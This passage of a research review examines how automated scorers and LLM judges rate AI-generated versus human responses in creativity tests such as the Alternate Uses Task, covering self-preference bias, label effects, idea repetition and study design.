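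That percentage may be too low for Ocsai and CLAUS, because the medians also include the semantic-distance tools. Those tools can penalise longer responses, so shortening the AI responses could have raised their scores there while lowering them on the trained scorers.

The experiment also leaves out one useful comparison. These invented scores show all four combinations of idea and wording:

| | Plain wording | AI-style wording |
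|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| AI ideas | 2.8 | 3.2 |

In this example, the AI responses score 0.6 higher than the human ones (3.2 against 2.6), with wording accounting for 0.4 of the gap and ideas for 0.2. Urban and colleagues tested every combination of ideas and wording except human ideas in AI-style wording. If human ideas also scored higher in that wording than in plain wording, style would clearly be inflating the scores. If they didn't, rewording the AI responses may have removed part of what made their ideas good, such as an explanation of how a use would work.

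*Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments* (Arora, Thabane and colleagues, 2025) compared 46 people with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. According to Domanti and colleagues, the researchers cut each AI response to its core idea before Ocsai scored it. For example, a response explaining how to fill a shoe with sand and pebbles and add a tiny toothpick rake was cut to "Portable Zen Garden". Ocsai still scored the AI models higher than the people, on both their median and their best ideas.

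Length can hardly explain the AI responses' lead, since it remains when they are only a few words long, but style might. "Portable Zen Garden" sounds like a product name, while a student with the same idea might have written "put sand in it and rake it". This result also agrees better with Domanti and colleagues' than it first appears, because in their data Ocsai still scored ChatGPT's shortened responses above the average student's.

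The AI models also beat people on 57 items from the Remote Associates Test, where style can't affect the score. This makes it more plausible that the models have a real advantage with word associations. However, the test measures convergent thinking, and the models' training data may have included published items and their answers.

Urban and Arora both relied on automated scores. Domanti and colleagues had blind human ratings, but only of the full responses, so none of the three studies can show whether people would also prefer the AI ideas in plain wording. Human panels in other comparisons give the fifth explanation little support. Haase and Hanel's raters scored the chatbots slightly below people on average, and Tang's judges preferred the ideas of human pairs to ChatGPT-assisted ones. But those panels judged other responses, and some of the AI models in Urban's and Arora's studies may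 have produced better ideas.

### What self-preference means

Domanti and colleagues call the bias they found self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use this term in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* for a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above texts by people or other models that human annotators consider equally good. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose the better of two unlabelled summaries. All three tended to choose their own, most strongly when a person had written the other.

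The models could also recognise their own work to some extent. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were over 90% accurate, and the versions that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

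Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation: models prefer text that they find predictable, and their own text happens to be predictable to them. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σ ln pᵢ / N)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives the i-th token after reading the ones before it, and N is the number of tokens. If a response has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of .5, the perplexity is 2. If the second token is less expected, with a probability of .125, the perplexity rises to 4.

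Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the model doing the judging had written them.

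If familiarity is the cause, the bias should extend to closely related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that it does. They had 12 models judge work that a program could check, such as code that must pass a test. Several favoured other models from their own family as well as themselves. When code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Most of the other judges had a much smaller bias towards their own work, and a few had none. Pombal and colleagues add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data or train one model on another's outputs.

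Some apparent self-preference is only poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured this by replacing the judging model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%. Subtracting its votes for other models' wrong answers left 6.5 percentage points. Across the four earlier studies they repeated, uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

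Originality has no answer key, so a study of creativity needs another standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of each response's quality from the judge's own score, much as the formula for AI-text bias subtracts the human raters' gap. It identifies the response's style and the judge's later training data as two influences on self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate all the selections on a scale from 1 to 7. The models wrote nothing, so differences in writing style could not affect the ratings. Each model's selections still followed a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

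Even so, the models didn't favour their own selections. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. On originality, the models rated their own selections 0.13 points lower than others'. These figures exclude two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them raises the average self-preference to 0.18 points. A further analysis of all ten judges, which let the bias differ between them, also found no significant self-preference. Choosing from a list is very different from inventing uses for a brick, but the result suggests that self-preference depends more on how a model words its ideas than on which ideas it chooses.

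### Does the term fit CLAUS?

CLAUS outputs only scores, so it can't favour text it generated itself. It also isn't closely related to ChatGPT. GPT-4o, which generated the AI responses in Domanti and colleagues' study, is more closely related to Ocsai, which runs on GPT-4o-mini.

If family resemblance caused the bias, Ocsai should have had more of it than CLAUS. It had less, both in points and relative to the spread of its scores. The correlations between scorers on ChatGPT's responses don't fit the family explanation either:

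| Pair of scorers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ocsai and CLAUS | .62 |
| CLAUS and GPT-4o | .49 |
| Ocsai and GPT-4o | .38 |

Ocsai and GPT-4o, the two scorers with related base models, agreed least. The two that agreed most have different base models, but both learned from human ratings of AUT responses. This points to something they learned from the ratings, such as a link between detail and originality. The evidence is indirect, because Ocsai's bunched scores and the randomness in GPT-4o's answers would also lower the correlation between them.

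Familiarity is also an odd explanation for the bias, because the scorer was trained on ratings from people who gave higher scores to uncommon ideas, and it should have learned to do the same. The explanation can still work if the scorer responds separately to ideas and wording, since a smooth, predictable sentence can describe a strange use for a fork. Domanti and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so their study can't test this.

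Of the three automated scorers, only GPT-4o scored responses generated by its own model, so only its bias could be self-preference in the strict sense. "AI-text bias" is a better term for the bias of the other two because it doesn't assume a cause.

*Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) combines Ocsai and CLAUS on the grounds that two different systems are less likely to produce errors specific to one model. That is sensible for human responses, but both scorers erred in the same direction on ChatGPT's responses, so averaging their scores would leave the bias in place.

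### Prompted models as judges of AI-written literature

Prompted models can also favour AI writing that they didn't produce. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A panel of 115 people and a prompted judge, Llama 3.3, rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The table gives the results of the formula for AI-text bias for four of the 11 qualities they rated.

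| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | AI-text bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |

People's ratings of the two sets of stories did not differ significantly on any of these qualities, while the judge rated the AI stories higher on all of them. The bias for overall creativity is near zero only because the judge scored both sets near the top of the scale. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story the maximum of 5, so the gap couldn't exceed 0.10.

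Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge, Llama 3.3, wrote none of the stories. Their other results fit the explanations based on wording and familiarity. The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores more closely than its scores for any other quality, and it tended to give higher originality scores to stories with more predictable text (lower perplexity).

A weakness of the human ratings is that translation could have hidden differences in style that readers of the originals would have noticed. The raters could read the stories in English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read those versions saw a human plot in AI wording.

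A study of Persian literature looked at agreement instead of average scores. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 100 short texts by human authors and 100 by GPT-3.5, many of them only one sentence long. Seven prompted models then rated the same texts. These are the models' average rank correlations with the human ratings:

| | Human texts | GPT-3.5 texts |
|---|---|---|
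| Originality | .396 | .401 |
| Creativity | .339 | .196 |
| Emotion | .196 | .089 |

Agreement on creativity was much lower for the AI texts (.196, against .339), but agreement on originality, which AUT scorers measure, was the same for both groups. The difference in creativity may also be due to chance. With 100 texts in each group, it is only about 1.1 standard errors for a single judge, and averaging seven judges helps little when they all rate the same texts. Lower agreement also doesn't mean that the models favoured the AI texts, since a judge can rank texts differently from people without scoring them higher overall.

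### Marking down work with an AI label

Labelling a passage as AI-written can make people and models less likely to prefer it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two passages matched the style better. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's passage.

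| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every row, so the differences come from the labels. GPT-4's share was 13.7 percentage points higher among people and 34.3 higher among models when the labels were swapped rather than correct. Queneau's fame could explain part of the effect, but the models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second study, 14 models judged one another's passages, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

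Without labels, the models did not favour GPT-4's writing, unlike the judge in Tutone and colleagues' study. However, these models compared two passages for style instead of rating one story, and the human writer was a celebrated novelist. Prompted models therefore do not always favour AI writing.

The effect of an AI label can also depend on the work and on the person judging it. In *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* (2024), people gave products lower creativity ratings when they knew AI had generated them, but only if the products were highly useful. The penalty was larger among people who felt more threatened by generative AI.

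The wording of the label also affects the scores that models give. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. The same model might therefore raise its score for a text labelled as its own and lower it for a text labelled "AI-generated".

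### Could a trained scorer underrate AI responses?

Neither Ocsai nor CLAUS receives a label saying who wrote a response, so such labels can't affect their scores. If a student and ChatGPT both answer "door stop", the scorer receives the same text. A careless researcher could still reveal the source by uploading responses that begin with "ChatGPT:" or contain a remark about being an AI.

A scorer could also pick up raters' prejudice against AI from its training data. Suppose a developer adds AI responses to the training set, and the raters recognise 80% of them and take half a point off each of those. The AI responses will then be rated 0.4 points too low on average. The scorer isn't told who wrote each response, but it can learn that a short label followed by a neat explanation tends to get a low rating. It would then penalise responses written that way, whether they came from ChatGPT or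 a student.

This can't have happened to CLAUS, because people wrote all of its training responses. It is a risk for anyone who tries to correct AI-text bias by training on AI responses, since removing the authors' names may not hide which responses AI wrote. The psychology students in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study usually recognised AI stories without labels.

No study seems to have found that a trained scorer underrated AI-written responses across a whole test. The nearest case is Haase and Hanel's study, in which the scorer underrated the chatbots' responses for the tyre but overrated those for the fork by about as much. One would expect a scorer trained without AI text to err in different directions for different objects, but with only five chatbots, these errors could also be due to chance.

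A trained scorer could also underrate the best AI responses while overrating the rest. If AUT scorers underrate the best work, as the metaphor scorers did, an exceptional idea would lose points whether it came from an AI or a person. Domanti and colleagues' data can't test this well, because their raters gave hardly any of ChatGPT's responses a high score.

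## Can automated scores show whether AI is more creative than people?

Automated scores alone can't show whether AI is more creative than people. AI has often scored higher than people on semantic distance and with trained scorers, but human raters who didn't know which ideas came from AI preferred AI's ideas in some studies and people's in others. Automated scorers also usually score each response separately, so an AI model that gives the same clever idea in most of its runs gets a high score for it every time.

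### One comparison, two scoring methods

*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai (based on GPT-3). People had 30 seconds per object to type creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Each chatbot did the same tasks in 11 separate sessions. The researchers told the chatbots how many ideas to give, roughly matching the numbers people gave, and limited each idea to three words because people's ideas were usually that short.

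The researchers scored the responses with SemDis and also had six people rate them from 1 to 5. The raters didn't know that AI had written any of the responses.

| | Chatbots | People | Gap in standard deviations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance, average idea | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Semantic distance, best idea | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Human rating, average idea | 2.91 | 2.47 | 1.0 |
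| Human rating, best idea | 3.61 | 3.18 | 0.8 |

Both methods favoured the chatbots as a group, but they disagreed about which chatbots beat people:

| | Semantic distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average idea | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4 only |
| Best idea | None | GPT-4 only |

The human raters also scored GPT-4 above the other two chatbots, although the three did not differ significantly in semantic distance. For the box, GPT-4 suggested a "cat amusement park", which the raters scored higher than the "cat playhouse" that GPT-3.5 and one person suggested. Koivisto and Grassini suggest that people may be better than automatic scoring at recognising surprise and other emotional elements in an idea.

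Semantic distance could also have exaggerated the chatbots' lead. Adding "DIY" to a response raised its score, although a "DIY cat bed" is the same idea as a "cat bed". The chatbots used "DIY" 14 times, while the much larger group of people used it only twice, so the researchers deleted the term before scoring.

The evidence that the best humans still outperform AI is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A person had the highest score for most single objects, but with 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions, the top scorer would probably be a person even if the two groups were equally good. When the human ratings for best ideas are averaged over all four objects, a chatbot has the highest score, at 4.63, and the top person has 4.25.

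### Giving people more time

Thirty seconds is very short for an AUT, and people have to type their answers while a chatbot doesn't. Carolus, Koch and Feng repeated the experiment in January 2024 with 100 people (*Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, 2025). Half had the original 30 seconds, and the other half had two minutes per object and were told that both quality and quantity mattered.

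The chatbots' average idea scored higher than people's in both versions, by semantic distance and by human ratings. The chatbots' best ideas also scored higher when people had 30 seconds, but with two minutes the difference was no longer significant by either method. People's best ideas had improved, while the chatbots' had not. Because the researchers changed the time and the instructions together, we can't tell which change helped.

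The human ratings in this study were noisy. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was .48 for people's responses and .30 for the chatbots'. Noise makes real differences harder to detect, so the lack of a significant gap in the two-minute version is weak evidence that people and chatbots were equal.

### A large lead without human raters

Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found a much larger advantage for AI. They asked 151 people and 151 separate GPT-4 sessions for uses for a fork and a rope, and paired each session with a person so that both gave the same number of ideas. For the fork, the average semantic distance was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. For the rope, it was 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.68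 for people, a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations.

The scores came from the older semantic-distance tool on the Open Creativity Scoring website, not from Ocsai. Hubert and colleagues had no human ratings, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could have been much less appropriate than people's. GPT-4's responses averaged 15.5 words, compared with 3.4 for people's. Length alone probably didn't create GPT-4's lead, since adding up more word vectors tends to lower semantic distance. But the longer responses contained many more words that could be far in meaning from "fork" or "rope" without making the idea any better.

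The table shows which source scored higher on average in these studies and in two from earlier sections.

| | AI | Semantic distance | Trained scorer | Blind human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and Hanel | Six early chatbots (people rated all but GPT-4) | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Koivisto and Grassini | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copy.ai | AI | – | AI |
| Carolus and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copy.ai, Bard | AI | – | AI |
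| Hubert and colleagues | GPT-4 | AI | – | – |
| Domanti and colleagues | GPT-4o | – | AI | People, slightly |

The studies' human ratings conflict too, so the automated scorer isn't the only reason for the different results. Another likely reason is the time limit. Domanti's students had three minutes per object, while Koivisto and Grassini's participants had 30 seconds. The studies also differed in the objects, the raters and the length of the AI responses.

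### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis depends less on any one panel or set of objects because it combines the results of many studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2025) pooled 115 effect sizes from 17 experiments in *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* According to Dolan (2025), in *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn’t outshined humans in creative idea generation*, the experiments dated from January 2022 to January 2025, and their judges didn't know which ideas came from AI.

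The pooled difference slightly favoured AI but wasn't statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage in originality depended on a few studies with very large effects. In separate analyses of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of the models differed significantly from people.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, also found no overall difference (−0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16). For GPT-4, however, they estimated an effect of 0.50 in AI's favour (0.13 to 0.87). The two meta-analyses therefore have similar results for AI models as a group but different results for GPT-4.

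These averages describe models that are now several generations old. Human raters have since judged some newer models' ideas more original than people's, so an AI lead is not always a product of automated scoring. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), this was true of every model tested, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Raters also found the AI ideas more useful and more worthy of investment, but less feasible.

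### The same good idea in every run

De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that a model asked for a creative idea returns the "most likely creative idea", one that people have often called creative before. If so, separate runs should often produce the same idea. Neither a human rater nor an automated scorer can detect this repetition from a single run.

In this invented example, ten people and ten runs of one model each give one use for a brick. Each use's rarity score is 1 − m/20, where m is how many of the 20 answers gave that use.

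| Use | People | Model runs | Trained scorer | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door stop | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | .85 |
| Paperweight | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | .90 |
| Bookend | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | .95 |
| Drum | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | .95 |
| Foot scrubber | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | .95 |
| Bed warmer | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | .85 |
| Red paint | 1 | 7 | 3.5 | .60 |
| Sundial | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | .95 |

The trained scorer gives the model an average of 3.5 and the people 2.25, but the people score higher on rarity, with .865 to the model's .685. The trained scorer gives the paint idea 3.5 all seven times because it receives only the object and the response.

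Rarity isn't a better measure of originality here, though. It ranks the door stop above the paint, and it lowers the score of the one person who thought of paint because a model had the same idea. One score measures how good a typical response is, and the other measures how much the responses repeat one another.

Real models do repeat themselves. Koivisto and Grassini noticed this in pilot tests, so they stopped at 11 sessions per chatbot. Hubert and colleagues also gave their participants the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and people 77.0, so its lists looked more creative. But "elephant" appeared 98 times in GPT-4's 151 lists and 11 times in people's. People used about 750 different words in total, and GPT-4 used about 320.

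### Counting ideas with MuseScorer

Measuring repetition in the AUT requires grouping responses that express the same idea. MuseScorer, which Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) call MuseRAG in *MUSERAG*, automates this step. It takes one response at a time and finds the ten existing groups closest in meaning. A language model then checks whether the response rephrases any of them. For instance, "hold papers down" would join "use as a paperweight". If nothing matches, the response starts a new group.

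The program then counts how many people gave each idea. The researchers tried four formulas, including the simple rarity score used above, and recommend one with fixed steps:

| Share of people who gave the idea | Points |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 3 |
| More than 1%, up to 3% | 2 |
| More than 3%, up to 10% | 1 |
| More than 10% | 0 |

In a sample of 109 people, an idea that only one person gave gets 3 points, and an idea that 11 people gave gets none. Each person's total is divided by the number of ideas they gave, so people don't score higher just for listing more ideas.

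Bangash and colleagues compared MuseScorer's groups with those of two research assistants who had sorted 5,703 ideas by hand. They used adjusted mutual information (AMI), where mutual information (MI) measures how much one person's grouping reveals about the other's:

AMI = (MI − MI expected by chance) / (maximum MI − MI expected by chance)

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance agreement. The two assistants' groupings had an AMI of .66 with each other, and those from the best version of MuseScorer had an AMI of .59 with one assistant's. Standard clustering methods reached at most .39 because they split the ideas into far too many groups. People's originality scores based on MuseScorer's groups correlated at .89 with those based on the same assistant's groups. Scores based on the two assistants' groups correlated at only .77 with each other, partly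 because one assistant had made about 400 groups per task and the other about 230.

These results make MuseScorer a promising way to count human ideas, but the researchers chose its best version using the same data, so the agreement may be slightly lower on other data. They also didn't test it on AI responses. If it treated a model's rewordings of one idea as different ideas, it would count each as rare and miss the repetition it was meant to measure.

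### How alike are different models?

Using several models instead of one doesn't necessarily make the ideas more varied. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models (.711) and people (.696) had nearly equal originality scores on the AUT, but the models' responses were more similar to one another than people's were. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas remained similar across models and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

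Answers from different companies' models may be becoming more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave ten AUT objects to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into a vector and measured the distance between the vectors of models from different companies. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest.

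Patel and colleagues showed only that the models' lists are becoming more alike. They suggest that the models are becoming less creative, but each list could still be more original than a typical person's. They also didn't check whether changes in list length explain some of the trend.

In October 2026, Moon, Johnson and colleagues compared 481 lists of uses for a brick or a knife, written by 241 people, with 481 lists containing the same numbers of ideas, written by GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They scored both sets with CLAUS, a trained scorer, and calculated how far each list went beyond the usual ideas with a similarity measure they call EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression).

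EDGE combines how isolated an idea is from dense clusters of similar ideas with how poorly it fits any single cluster. The second part is 1 minus the idea's strongest cluster membership, so an idea whose strongest membership is .9, in the "building" cluster, scores .1 on this part, and an idea whose strongest membership is .4 scores .6. The final score averages both parts over three language models that convert text into vectors.

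People's lists scored 1.3 standard deviations higher on EDGE than GPT-5-mini's. The researchers then tested whether lists with higher EDGE scores also got higher scores from CLAUS. The table gives the standardised slopes.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brick and knife, GPT-5-mini | .45 | −.11 |
| Brick, 66 models from Patel's study | .66 | −.01 |

Among people, a high CLAUS score tended to go with ideas outside the common clusters, but this was not true of AI lists. A high average CLAUS score is therefore not evidence that a model's ideas are unusual, even if the same average would suggest this for a group of people.

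Idea length probably doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5-mini used about 11 words per brick idea and people about four, but the 66 models used fewer than two, and their slope was also close to zero. Measurement noise may explain part of it. If AI lists differ little in EDGE, more of the measured variation is noise, which pulls the slope towards zero.

People rated only the human responses in this study, so it can't show whether they would rate GPT-5-mini's ideas above or below the human ones. CLAUS overrated AI text in Domanti and colleagues' data, and these ratings can't be used to check whether it did so here.

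### What a sound comparison needs

A sound comparison between AI and people needs blind human ratings of both, responses of similar length, equal numbers of ideas and a measure of repetition. None of the main Alternate Uses Task (AUT) studies has all four.

| | Blind ratings of both | Similar length | Equal numbers of ideas | Repetition measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koivisto and Grassini | Yes | Yes | Roughly | No |
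| Carolus and colleagues | Yes, but noisy | Yes, after shortening | In one version | No |
| Hubert and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Not for the AUT |
| Domanti and colleagues | Full responses only | Only after shortening | No | No |
| Moon, Johnson and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with GPT-5-mini | Yes, as similarity |

The raters need to see responses from people and models in one shuffled list. Researchers can best match length before anyone writes, for example by asking both for one sentence of about ten words. Koivisto and Grassini's three-word limit made the responses comparable, but they acknowledge that it limited the chatbots. If researchers shorten responses afterwards instead, people have to rate the shortened versions too.

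The number of ideas matters most when researchers compare best ideas. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each extra idea raised the rating of the best one by about 0.14 points, a result they corrected in *Author Correction* (2024) after finding an error in their code. Three extra ideas would raise that rating by about 0.42 points, about the same as the chatbots' lead of 0.40.

Rarity scores also require equal numbers of people and model runs. Suppose the model in the brick example had 100 runs instead of ten and never suggested a door stop. The door stop's rarity would rise from .85 to .97, although three in ten people still gave it.

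Researchers also have to decide whether to compare single answers or collections of ideas. In the brick example, someone who asks the model once gets an idea that scores 3.5, while a randomly chosen person's idea scores 2.25 on average. But the ten people produce four different ideas that score at least 3, and the ten model runs produce only three.
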